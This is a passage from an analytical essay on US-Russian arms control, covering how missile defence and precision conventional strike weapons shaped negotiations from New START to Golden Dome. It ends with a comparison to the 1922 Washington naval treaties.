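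The new treaty let each side arrange its forces as it liked, so Russia could keep its multiple-warhead missiles. The American defence also barely existed yet. Bellona quotes a remark to reporters in Kyrgyzstan that the defence existed "in virtual space, not in reality", so Russia had no need to retaliate. The Arms Control Association suggested that Moscow reacted mildly because it did not expect the United States to deploy a national defence soon.

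### How New START handled the dispute

START was due to expire in December 2009, and Barack Obama's administration wanted a replacement with inspections and lower limits. At a first meeting in Rome that April, the Russian delegation warned that it would be "extremely difficult" to find common ground if the talks ignored missile defence. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator, replied that they had to stay "laser-focused" on offensive arms. She said it helped that Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had given the negotiators a narrow mandate. Semenov, who worked from leaked American cables, found that the Russians were fairly willing to discuss missile defence outside the talks. But they insisted that the treaty acknowledge its connection to offensive arms, and said Moscow could not sign otherwise.

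In the preamble, the two sides therefore recognise that strategic offensive and defensive arms are interrelated, that this will matter more as nuclear arms are reduced, and that existing defences do not undermine either side's offensive forces, but the preamble sets no limits. A binding article bars both sides from converting launchers for intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles into interceptor launchers, or the reverse. This barely constrained Washington, because it could build new silos if it wanted more interceptors.

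Moscow had also wanted the treaty to list a significant build-up of missile defences as a reason for withdrawal. The Americans refused to put this in the main text, so each government issued its own statement in April 2010, much as Obukhov and Brooks had done in 1991. Russia declared that the treaty could work only if the United States did not build up its missile defences, and that a build-up that threatened Russian nuclear forces could justify withdrawal. The United States answered that its defences were not meant to affect the balance with Russia and that it would keep improving them.

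Moscow traded telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, for the clauses on offence and defence. Semenov writes that the Americans wanted to keep exchanging it mainly to satisfy the Senate. The Russian military objected that Washington could use the data to improve its missile defences. In the end Russia agreed to share telemetry from up to five launches a year, without data on how the missile's stages accelerate, and the United States accepted the clauses. This small package worked because each side made a fairly minor concession that the other needed at home.

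The two legislatures then interpreted the treaty in opposite ways. *Nuclear Reductions After New START*, by Diakov, Miasnikov and Kadyshev, compared the legislatures' positions in May 2011, and Semenov gives further details.

| | US Senate, December 2010 | Russian parliament, January 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The preamble | Does not limit US missile defence plans | Is an important part of the treaty |
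| A build-up of US defences | Russia's statement creates no obligation for the United States | Russia may withdraw if defences significantly weaken its nuclear forces |
| Next steps on defences | Deploy a defence against limited attack "as soon as possible" | Address them together with further arms control |
| Next negotiations | Seek talks on Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons | Discuss those weapons only along with missile defence, conventional strategic weapons, space and the conventional balance |

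The disagreement over the preamble did no immediate harm, because each government could tell its legislators what they wanted to hear and still keep to the limits. But Russia's ground for withdrawal was vaguer than in 1991. Anyone could see whether the United States had left the ABM Treaty, whereas governments can argue for years about whether a defence "significantly" weakens a nuclear force. The instructions for the next negotiations did more harm, because each legislature had tied further cuts to subjects the other side was reluctant to discuss.

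### Why the same defence matters more after a cut

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an American first strike destroyed 90% of Russia's deployed warheads and a missile defence then stopped 20 of the rest. The share of its retaliation that Russia loses is the number of warheads stopped divided by the number that survived the first strike. The middle row below uses the cut of up to a third that Obama proposed in 2013.

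| Deployed warheads | Survive the first strike | Stopped | Get through | Share of retaliation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 155 | 20 | 135 | 13% |
| About 1,030 | 103 | 20 | 83 | 19% |
| 500 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |

The defence is the same in each row. If Russia had 500 warheads, a defence could stop only about six before Russia lost more than 13% of its retaliation, so a limit on interceptors would have to fall along with the limit on warheads.

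These results depend heavily on how many warheads survive. If 30% of Russia's 1,550 warheads survived, the defence would stop only 4% of the survivors. After a mutual cut, the United States would also have fewer warheads to attack with. If this raised the surviving share from 10% to 20%, Russia would have 100 of its 500 warheads left, and the defence would stop 20% of those, half the figure in the table.

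The actual US system against intercontinental missiles had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. Its interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of some twenty tests since 1999. If each one were fired at a different warhead and 55% hit, they would stop about 24, slightly more than in the table. But commanders would probably fire several at each warhead. If they fired four at each, they could engage only 11 warheads, and would stop nearly all of those if the interceptors' misses were independent of one another. The system would then stop about 7% of 155 warheads, or 21% of 50.

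Decoys lower these figures a great deal. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defence can't tell them apart by their paths. If each warhead came with four indistinguishable decoys, only about two of the ten or eleven objects destroyed would be warheads, which is 1% of 155 warheads or 4% of 50. Extra interceptors don't help if they are all fired at the same balloon. The tests were also much simpler than a Russian attack would be.

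Semenov, writing for a Moscow think tank, concedes that American defences are currently too few and too weak to limit Russia's retaliation. Diakov and colleagues report that the Russian military worried less about the existing system than about what it might become. Semenov's main example of how it could grow is the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor that the United States can base in Poland or on ships near Russian naval bases. One destroyed a mock intercontinental missile in a November 2020 test. The American navy could eventually deploy many more of them than the 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California, so that figure may be a poor guide to the size of American defences in the 2030s.

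Missile defence and warhead limits are therefore connected, but only weakly at the numbers discussed since 2010. Moscow has a much better argument for refusing a limit of 500 warheads than one of 1,000.

### The American case against limits on defence

American governments since 2001 have refused to limit missile defences mainly because of countries other than Russia. Bush spoke of terrorists and limited attacks in 2002, and North Korea later became the main example. In March 2013 the United States ordered 14 of its 44 interceptors in response to North Korean tests. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in 2017.

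A defence small enough to reassure Russia might be too small to stop a North Korean attack. At four interceptors per target, 44 interceptors can engage 11 missiles, which might be enough against a small arsenal without decoys. If Russia had 500 warheads and wanted to lose no more than 13% of its retaliatory strike to missile defence, the United States would have to accept a defence that could stop only about six missiles. North Korea would not be a party to the agreement and could build a seventh. At 1,550 warheads, the United States could have a defence that deals with North Korea without troubling Russia much, but each further cut would reduce the size of the defence that Russia could accept.

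The Senate makes a limit on missile defence even less likely. A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes there, and in its New START resolution the Senate required the president to certify that the planned defences in Europe and the modernisation of the interceptors at home would go ahead. An administration that accepted limits on them would probably fail to win Senate approval for the treaty. It could offer Moscow data or assurances without a vote, but the next president could withdraw them.

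The United States accepted strict limits on missile defence from 1972 to 2002, so it could in principle do so again. In 1972, however, it had no reason to fear a missile attack from North Korea, and the country that did threaten it, the Soviet Union, signed the treaty.

### From Lisbon to the suspension, 2010–2023

At a summit in Lisbon in November 2010, NATO decided to build a missile defence for all its members, and Russia agreed to discuss taking part. Moscow proposed a joint system divided into sectors. Russia would cover its own territory and neighbouring states to the south, NATO would cover its southern flank, and neither would point its ground sensors towards the inside of the defended area. Diakov and colleagues observe that each side would have had to trust the other with its security, as only close allies do. They add that Russia could contribute radars and other technology, but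 not enough to build its part of the system. NATO wanted instead to link separate systems and share launch data, and the two sides never agreed on a design.

Obama tried a smaller step in 2013. He wrote to Putin proposing a legally binding agreement to exchange data on missile defences, and in Berlin that June he offered to seek a cut of up to a third in deployed warheads. Semenov cites a Russian newspaper report that the agreement would have bound only the administration that signed it. Moscow wanted a binding guarantee that the defences in Europe were not directed against Russia. Washington had just cancelled the last phase of its European plan, which was to include interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles, but Putin's foreign policy adviser, Yuri Ushakov, said there had been no shift on missile defence.

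Russia then put off discussing further cuts until both countries had met New START's limits, in 2018. Thomas Countryman, a former US official, told Semenov that the two sides could not agree "upon what's on the table and what is not". Semenov also blames the quarrel over Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had taken refuge in Russia, and Obama's poor relations with Congress, which made Moscow doubt that he could deliver.

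In 2020 Donald Trump's administration asked for a freeze on all nuclear warheads, with new inspections, before it would extend New START. It also wanted China to join. Russia responded by proposing a "security equation" that would cover everything affecting the strategic balance. Semenov lists what one side or the other wanted to include: missile defence, long-range precision weapons, intermediate-range missiles, weapons in space, short-range nuclear weapons, and cyber threats to critical infrastructure. He supports the idea, but says it would take package deals and trade-offs.

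When Joe Biden offered a plain five-year extension of New START in early 2021, Russia accepted without asking for any of this. Moscow had made missile defence a condition for further cuts, but it did not risk losing the existing limits over the issue.

The two countries began talks on the wider agenda in 2021, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended them. A year later Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia stopped sending data and receiving inspectors, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. Putin complained that Washington had forgotten the link between offensive and defensive arms, but most of his argument was about the war, and he also wanted British and French nuclear forces to count. Russia had reserved the right in 2010 to withdraw from the treaty over a missile defence build-up, but it suspended its participation mainly for other reasons.

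### Golden Dome and the expiry of New START

Trump ordered a much larger missile defence in January 2025. The programme, which he later named Golden Dome, is meant to include interceptors in space. In May 2025 he put its cost at about $175 billion. The order covered attacks by "peer" adversaries as well as by smaller states, which undercut the long-standing American assurance that the defences were not meant for Russia.

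Interceptors in space could also hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys, so a single hit could destroy ten warheads. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a small share would be near the launch sites at any moment. Russia could exploit this by launching many missiles at once. Golden Dome might therefore work much better than the present system, or it might cost much more without working much better. Russian planners who have to decide on forces for the next twenty years would probably assume that it will work much better.

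Russian diplomats describe the Golden Dome programme as offensive. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative in Geneva, said in August 2026 that it included offensive strike capabilities, according to the state news agency РИА Новости's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026). In October another diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told the UN General Assembly that the United States would soon deploy weapons in space under the programme. According to Вести's *МИД*, he called this evidence that American activity in space was aggressive.

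In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired. The offer would hold only if the United States did the same and took no steps that would "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence potentials". He pointed in particular to American plans for interceptors in space. This condition was milder than Gorbachev's at Reykjavik because it did not require Washington to promise anything about research or testing. But Putin did not specify which steps would break the deal, and Golden Dome was already under way.

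American opponents of the offer included Weaver (2026), who argued in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest* that China's build-up would require the United States to have more warheads than New START allowed. He added that Washington could not check Russian compliance, because the offer did not bring back inspections. He also objected to two nuclear-armed Russian weapons of intercontinental range that the treaty did not cover, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Putin had presented both in 2018 as ways around American missile defences, so Russia's response to those defences gave Americans another reason to refuse limits on offensive arms.

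New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Trump said he wanted "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that included China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. China has consistently refused to join reduction talks. It has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each.

### What Moscow asks for in 2026

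Russia's stated conditions for new talks have become mostly political. In June 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said productive talks would first require noticeable shifts in American policy towards Russia, and that there had been none. Российская газета's *Рябков* (2026) also reports his view that Britain and France must take part in any discussion.

Ryabkov restated the position in an August interview, which the state news agency summarised in *Россия открыта для диалога по стратегической стабильности, заявил Рябков* (РИА Новости, 2026). He said Russia remained open to a settlement if the United States was ready to deal with it as an equal and take account of "all factors" affecting strategic stability. He also said Putin's offer on the New START limits had treated a new dialogue as part of normalising relations and resolving fundamental disagreements about security. At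 a briefing after a BRICS summit, he complained that Washington was trying to push Russia out of energy markets (Говорит Москва, *Рябков сообщил о готовности России к диалогу с США по стратегической стабильности*).

None of these reports quotes Ryabkov as naming missile defence. It surely belongs among "all factors", and Moscow's criticism of Golden Dome shows that it still cares about the issue. But cancelling the programme would meet only part of what Ryabkov asked for. His demand for better relations before arms talks resembles Nixon's position in early 1969 more than Gorbachev's insistence on the word "laboratory". It is also harder to satisfy than Gorbachev's demand, because no treaty clause can define how much American policy must change.

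Some Russian officials have sounded less pessimistic than others. On 20 October the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the two countries urgently needed to resume their dialogue (РИА Новости, *Песков*, 2026). Ryabkov said the same day that he saw no basis for it. He said that officials met only occasionally, on the margins of multilateral meetings (Миронов, *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*, 2026). Some practical arrangements have survived. In June Ryabkov said that Moscow would not dismantle the existing agreements on missile launches and large exercises, and that the hotlines still worked (Куницына, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*).

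Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

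The next day reporters asked Ryabkov whether arms control talks would now resume. According to РИА Новости's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026), he said the summit might become a starting point but there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries.

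## Precision conventional strike, and whether Russia's conditions were sincere

Since 2011 Russia has wanted any further nuclear treaty to cover American precision conventional weapons as well as missile defences. The precision weapons are missiles with ordinary explosives that can land within a few metres of a target hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Russian officials say the United States could destroy part of Russia's nuclear force with these missiles, without using nuclear weapons itself, and then use its missile defences against whatever Russia fired back.

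### What a conventional missile could do to a silo

A missile silo is a concrete and steel shaft with an armoured door. It protects the missile inside from a nearby nuclear explosion, so a conventional warhead has to go off within metres of the silo to destroy the missile. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, calculated how close two types of American cruise missile would have to get. The Tomahawk is launched from ships and submarines, and the smaller JASSM from aircraft.

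In the attack Snyder describes, the cruise missile buries itself in the soil beside the silo and explodes there, so it doesn't have to break through the silo door. Inside, the nuclear missile hangs in a suspension that absorbs shocks, but a strong enough jolt to the silo wall throws the missile against its cage, breaking the missile. Because the details of these suspensions are secret, Snyder worked out how violently the ground moves in a nuclear explosion just strong enough to destroy the silo, and then how close a conventional explosion must be to match it. For the hardest Russian silos, a Tomahawk must explode within about 8.9 metres of the silo's centre, and a JASSM within about 5.7 metres.

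The chance of destroying the silo then depends on accuracy, which engineers measure by C, the radius of the circle in which half the shots land. If R is the lethal radius, one arriving missile destroys the silo with probability 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²). The first two rows below are Snyder's results, and the last two apply the same formula to less accurate missiles.

| Half of shots land within | Tomahawk | JASSM |
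|---|---|---|
| 2 m | Almost 100% | 99.7% |
| 3 m | 99.8% | 92% |
| 6 m | 78% | 47% |
| 10 m | 42% | 20% |

The US government says its precision weapons are accurate to better than 3 metres. At that accuracy, a Tomahawk is more likely to destroy a Russian silo than the 90-kiloton nuclear warhead on a Trident submarine missile, which has an 89% chance. Under pessimistic assumptions throughout, including an accuracy of 4 metres, Snyder still estimated an 80% chance for the Tomahawk and 59% for the JASSM. But it is unclear how well either missile performs without satellite navigation, which Russia would certainly try to jam.

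All these figures assume that the missile reaches its target. A Tomahawk flies at about 890 kilometres an hour and takes nearly two hours to cover its 1,600-kilometre range, which gives Russia time to shoot it down or to launch the targeted missile. Snyder does not settle how well air defences would perform, and thinks a large attack would be much harder to hide than a small one. Three Russian authors argued in a military journal in 2015 that the whole threat was illusory. But they considered only direct hits on the silo door, and Snyder's lethal area for a Tomahawk is about eight times as large as the door.

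Mobile launchers are much less sturdy than silos, so a near miss would be enough, but the attacker has to find them first, and they move. Miasnikov (2013), a Russian specialist on these weapons, lists retargeting in flight among the capabilities a weapon needs to attack nuclear forces. Command posts mostly stay in place, and Baklitskiy (2020), in *Solving the Strategic Equation*, points out that accurate weapons are well suited to attacking them and that such an attack could itself set off a nuclear war.

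Nuclear cuts make a given stock of conventional missiles more dangerous. Suppose an attacker has 600 cruise missiles, and each has an even chance of getting through and destroying its target. If there are 300 silos, the attacker can fire two missiles at each, and about 75 silos survive. If a treaty has reduced the silos to 150, the attacker can fire four at each, and only about nine survive. These numbers are invented, and they hold only if the missiles fail independently, whereas jamming or early warning could defeat most of them at once. They also exclude Russia's mobile missiles and submarines, which are its main protection against such an attack. Still, the link between precision weapons and warhead limits is substantive, and it gets stronger as the limits fall.

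### Why Moscow joined the two threats

Russian officials described precision strike and missile defence as a single problem well before New START. In October 2007 Anatoly Antonov, then head of the Russian foreign ministry's disarmament department, told NATO diplomats that the American strike plans, combined with a global missile defence, became "a means for world domination". The Carnegie Endowment quotes Vladimir Putin as saying in December 2013 that the combination "could negate all previous agreements" on strategic nuclear weapons.

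The arithmetic supports considering precision conventional weapons and missile defence together. In the earlier example of a nuclear first strike, 155 Russian warheads survived and a missile defence stopped 20, or 13%. If conventional missiles destroyed a third of those survivors, 103 would be left, and the same defence would stop 19% of them. Precision weapons would therefore help the American defence as much as a treaty that cut Russia's warheads by a third.

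According to Miasnikov, in *Strategic Conventional Arms*, people in the United States also linked conventional strike to missile defence, often describing it as the first layer because it could destroy a hostile state's missiles before launch. They had countries such as North Korea in mind, but a Russian planner could reasonably notice that the same logic applied to Russia.

### Prompt Global Strike

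Moscow complained most about an American programme called Conventional Prompt Global Strike. The Pentagon defined the mission in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021). The Pentagon wanted to be able to hit a target anywhere on Earth with a conventional weapon in as little as an hour, without needing forces nearby. Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, lists the uses the programme's supporters proposed, including destroying North Korean nuclear weapons, attacking Chinese antisatellite weapons and killing terrorists.

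The quickest way to get such a weapon was to put conventional warheads on existing nuclear missiles. In the mid-2000s the Navy asked for money to do this with a small number of Tridents, but Congress refused. Critics worried that Russia would mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. The Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency tried a boost-glide design, in which a rocket releases a vehicle that glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course on the way. They suspended the intercontinental version after test failures.

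In 2012 the Pentagon dropped "global" from the mission and began to consider gliders on intermediate-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a wider shift of money towards weapons for regional wars. The Army's version, Dark Eagle, has a reported range of 1,725 miles, or about 2,800 kilometres. In November 2026 the general in charge of the Army's munitions said of the first battery, "It is fully fielded" (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, says the system has four launchers and eight missiles. The Navy is producing the same missile and plans to put it on a stealth destroyer first.

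Twenty-three years after the Pentagon defined the mission, the Army has one battery with eight missiles. It could not do much to Russia's silos even if every missile hit one. Snyder adds that a glider would have to carry as much explosive as a cruise missile to do as much damage by shaking the ground. The planned intercontinental gliders would have carried less than 100 kilograms, compared with about 450 in a Tomahawk.

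Cruise missiles were always a larger danger than hypersonic gliders, which Moscow complained about most loudly and the United States had the most trouble building. By 2008 the Navy had converted four ballistic missile submarines to carry up to 154 Tomahawk cruise missiles each, or 616 in all. Baklitskiy concludes that "the same old conventional cruise missiles" remain the biggest problem, and that gliders may stay too few and too expensive to matter.

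### New START's counting rule

During the New START talks, Russia asked for a ban on conventional warheads on strategic ballistic missiles. The United States refused, but agreed to count these warheads as if they were nuclear. Each missile carrying them counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and each warhead counted toward the limit of 1,550 warheads.

If the United States had put four conventional warheads on each of 24 Tridents, those 96 warheads would have counted towards its limit of 1,550, leaving room for at most 1,454 nuclear ones. It could still build the conventional weapon, but deploying it meant giving up nuclear warheads, which Russia also feared. The two governments did not have to agree on whether conventional missiles were destabilising; the preamble only noted their "impact". The rule also made inspection easier, since it is nearly impossible to tell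 a conventionally armed missile from a nuclear-armed one. The US defence secretary, Robert Gates, told the Senate that any such conventional force would be too small to weaken the nuclear deterrent.

But the rule applied only to missiles that followed a ballistic path for most of their flight and had a range above 5,500 kilometres if launched from land, or above 600 kilometres if launched from a submarine. The Obama administration argued that boost-glide weapons fell outside the definition because they glide for most of their flight. Russia could raise the matter in the treaty's consultative commission, but the United States did not have to delay deployment while the two sides argued. Russia's nuclear-armed glider, Avangard, did count because it sits on a missile that the treaty already covered.

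Cruise missiles on ships and attack submarines were outside the treaty as well. The new rules were looser than the old ones for the four converted submarines. The original START had counted each submarine as 24 ballistic missile launchers, although it carried only cruise missiles. New START let the United States remove all 96 from the count once it had shown Russian inspectors that the tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles. Miasnikov also found a loophole for intercontinental missiles on open launch pads, which the old treaty had banned and the new one did not count.

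The rule resolved only part of Russia's complaint at best. It counted conventional missiles toward the cap if they looked like nuclear ones, but neither country ever built any, and it left out the cruise missiles that could do the most damage. A limit on AI training runs would have a similar gap if it left out military AI.

### Was the concern genuine?

The complaint dates back to at least 1999, when Russian analysts were writing about a conventional threat to their silos after NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Around the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, Russian military experts described their own calculations to Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state. According to Snyder, who cites Talbott's account, they had calculated that the United States could destroy 90% of Russia's strategic arsenal with nuclear and precision conventional weapons together. Russia's 2009 national security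 strategy and 2010 military doctrine both listed precision weapons among the main dangers to the country. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* still describes American long-range precision strike as a reason Moscow worries about whether its nuclear forces would survive.

The early dates of Russia's statements are better evidence of sincerity than their number, because governments can repeat an excuse for decades. Russian experts raised their fear of precision weapons with Talbott years before Obama proposed going below New START's limits, so they did not invent it to fend off his proposal. But the fear did not make cuts impossible, since Russia signed the 2002 treaty, with its lower warhead limit, while its experts held it.

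Russia's own precision weapons are the usual evidence that its conditions were insincere, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a country that fears a weapon has good reason to acquire it. The United States, for example, cited Russian and Chinese hypersonic gliders as a reason to speed up its own. Russia has built long-range conventional cruise missiles for ships and aircraft, the air-launched Kinzhal ballistic missile and the hypersonic Zircon. Schneider (2018), in *Russia and Conventional Deterrence*, quotes the 2014 military doctrine, which gives precision weapons a role in Russia's strategic deterrence. These programmes do show that Moscow was unlikely to accept a ban that applied equally to both sides.

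The vagueness of the demand casts more doubt on Russia's sincerity, because an American negotiator who wanted to meet it would not have known what to offer. In 2011 Miasnikov, who took the threat seriously, conceded that Moscow had not clearly said which weapons it meant, apart from conventional warheads on ballistic missiles. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, was no more precise in 2013. He said Russia could not cut only nuclear arsenals and leave out weapons in which "some of our partners" had an "indisputable quantitative and qualitative advantage" (The Moscow Times).

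Russia had other reasons to keep its warheads. *Russian nuclear weapons 2025* lists parity with the United States, national prestige and compensation for weaker conventional forces, alongside a real belief that American missile defences are a future risk. In February 2016 Ryabkov gave missile defence and Prompt Global Strike as reasons for refusing new talks, but MEMRI's translations of the interviews show that he also objected to possible weapons in space, the arsenals of other nuclear states and American sanctions on Russia's defence industry. If the United States had cancelled its entire strike programme that year, it would have met only one of these conditions.

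A government that truly fears a weapon should be able to say how many would be too many. It should also spend money on protecting itself whether or not anyone is negotiating, ease its demand when the danger shrinks, and accept a good offer, or at least discuss it. Russia's record on naming a number is poor. Its record on protecting itself is better, since it invested in air defences and in making its nuclear forces more likely to survive, though both also help against other threats. Whether it eased its demand as the danger shrank is hard to judge. Moscow kept complaining about Prompt Global Strike after the Pentagon lowered its ambitions in 2012, but the threat from American cruise missiles remained.

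The fourth had one partial test. The Russian scholar Alexei Arbatov said in 2010 that the United States had proposed limits on long-range sea-launched cruise missiles during the New START talks, and that the Russian side refused to discuss them. Miasnikov reports this in a footnote. If the offer covered conventional Tomahawks, the refusal is strong evidence that Moscow was not serious. But Washington had just decided to retire its nuclear Tomahawks, so an offer that covered only nuclear missiles would have restricted only Russia. Arbatov's remark, as Miasnikov gives it, does not make clear which missiles the offer covered.

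Internal records like the Politburo notes of February 1987 would be better evidence than any of this, but no comparable notes from Putin's government are public. Most likely, Russian military planners were genuinely worried, and political leaders who had several reasons to avoid further cuts found that worry useful. If so, a deal on precision weapons would have removed a real objection but might not have produced a treaty.

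### The trades that specialists proposed

Baklitskiy suggests unequal limits on conventional cruise missiles, modelled on an arrangement that accompanied the original START. In 1991 Washington and Moscow each declared that it would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea. They also promised to exchange their plans for the next five years every year. The United States was planning to have 637 missiles and the Soviet Union had 100, so the arrangement let the United States keep its large lead. The declarations were politically rather than legally binding.

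That precedent is less encouraging than it appears, because the ceiling was above what either side planned and neither had to give anything up. A ceiling of 880 conventional missiles would also do little to protect Russia's silos, since New START allowed Russia only 700 deployed missiles and bombers in total. Russian planners would at least know how large the threat could be, which would be some help because they otherwise have to assume the worst.

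Other proposals covered different weapons. Arbatov wanted air-launched conventional missiles to count under the same warhead ceiling as nuclear ones, which would extend New START's approach to bombers. He would have covered shorter-range aircraft in a separate agreement on conventional forces. Steven Pifer, a former US diplomat, proposed a cap on American boost-glide weapons. He thought Washington would find it hard to limit its cruise missiles and suggested that the two sides only discuss those. Acton and two colleagues saw no realistic way to limit conventional missiles at sea and proposed exchanging data instead. Baklitskiy doubts that transparency alone would satisfy Moscow.

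Miasnikov suggested that Russia might make concessions on its short-range nuclear weapons in exchange for limits on missile defence and conventional strike. He pointed out that New START had worked even though Russia wanted cuts in American forces while the United States wanted information about Russian ones. This was the proposal with the most obvious gain for Washington, because the US Senate already wanted talks on Russia's short-range weapons.

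Governments negotiated none of these. *A Non-Ideological Reframing of US-Russian Arms Control Agenda* (2016) attributes this to the conflicting resolutions that the two legislatures passed when they ratified New START. The US Senate's resolution ruled out negotiations on long-range conventional weapons and missile defence. Even without the resolutions, Baklitskiy sees little reason for the United States to bargain, because it is ahead in these weapons and wants them for a possible war with China, which has a large missile arsenal and would not be bound by a US-Russian treaty. American presidents also often use conventional Tomahawks in ordinary wars, where they cannot use nuclear warheads.

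Inspection would be difficult as well. American warships fire cruise missiles, air defence missiles and anti-submarine weapons from the same launch tubes, and the Navy does not want Russian inspectors to learn what is in each one. Baklitskiy suggests that the Navy could confine missile defence interceptors to a limited number of ships that look different from the rest. The same might work for cruise missiles, but the Navy would lose much of the flexibility that shared tubes provide.

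A deal between Washington and Moscow would also leave out a growing share of the missiles, because other countries own them. Britain already has the Tomahawk, and Snyder lists Australia, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands as future owners. Poland and Finland, which are much closer to Russia's silos than the United States is, have the JASSM.

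## A broad package and a narrow deal: the Washington treaties of 1922 and the Iran deal of 2015

Russia and the United States never negotiated a treaty that limited warheads, missile defences and precision weapons together. In 1922 the main naval powers negotiated a package about as broad. They limited their battleships, and at the same conference they dealt with fortified islands in the Pacific, an alliance that worried the United States, and their rivalry over China. In 2015 Iran and six other countries agreed on a narrower deal, which limited Iran's nuclear programme but not its missiles or its conduct in the Middle East.

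### The battleship ratio

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in a naval race that all three had trouble paying for. In his report as New Zealand's delegate, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, Salmond (1922) counts fifteen American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) under construction and fourteen Japanese ones under construction or ready to start. Britain was preparing four more at about £10 million each. Japan was spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy, according to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), a critical American essay.

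Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference in November 1921 with a detailed plan for ten years without new capital ships and a fixed ratio of 5:5:3 for the American, British and Japanese fleets. The final text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, with smaller quotas for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

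These were real cuts. The United States gave up thirty ships, including fifteen unfinished ones on which it had already spent $332 million, while Britain gave up twenty and Japan eighteen. The unfinished ships would have been among the most powerful in the world, although the American essay fairly objected that more than half of the scrapped tonnage consisted of ships mostly too old, slow or weakly armed to fight in a modern fleet.

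Japan wanted a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage because its navy had calculated that it needed at least that much to win a war in the western Pacific. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the US Navy's assessment was basically the same, which is why the American delegation held out for 60%. Since the two navies agreed on roughly how much tonnage Japan needed to win, no ratio could reassure both of them, and the negotiators had to change something else.

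### The fortification clause

Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, was an admiral and the navy minister. In early December he told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he did not know how he could justify 60% to his people. He said that news of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan. He suggested that the United States stop adding to its bases at Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave several Japanese islands unfortified in return. A State Department memorandum of a 1936 meeting quotes the minutes of this conversation at length.

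Hughes first suggested that either country could fortify its islands after notifying the other, which could then end the whole naval agreement. This was close to the right of withdrawal that Moscow reserved in 1991. The two sides instead settled on a ban that exempted Hawaii. Article XIX of the naval treaty froze fortifications and naval bases on most American islands in the Pacific, on Hong Kong and other British islands east of the 110th meridian, and on Japan's outlying islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan). Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain could still build a base there.

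Salmond explains that the purpose was to stop each country from using new bases to bring itself effectively closer to the others. Manila is about 4,800 miles from Hawaii by way of Guam, but only about 1,500 from Guam and less than 1,400 from Japan's main naval bases. Suppose a fleet loses a tenth of its original strength for every thousand miles between its base and the battle, and that the entire American and Japanese battle fleets meet off the Philippines.

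| Japan's ratio and the American base | American strength | Japanese strength | Japan's strength relative to America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, Hawaii only | 272,000 tons | 271,000 tons | 100% |
| 60%, Guam | 445,000 tons | 271,000 tons | 61% |
| 70%, Guam | 445,000 tons | 316,000 tons | 71% |

The rate of loss is an assumption, but the order of the rows doesn't depend much on it. Japan was better off with 60% and an undeveloped Guam than it would have been with 70% and an American base there. The link between bases and battleships was therefore substantive, since a base at Guam would have changed what the American fleet could do even without negotiations.

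The American essay went further and called the argument over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. It estimated that the Japanese fleet could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks, and that the United States would need about three years to regain a base in the region. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, calls the ratio "a disastrous mistake". He argues that it offended Japan, while the fortification clause took away the British and American superiority that was supposed to justify it.

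However, the United States probably gave up very little. At the 1936 meeting, an American admiral said his country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and a general said the army considered them indefensible. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) argues that arms control typically ratifies decisions states have already made, and the American side of Article XIX fits that description well. Washington gave up an option it was unlikely to use, and Kato got something he badly needed. Trades like this are the best argument for adding issues to a negotiation.

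### The alliance and China

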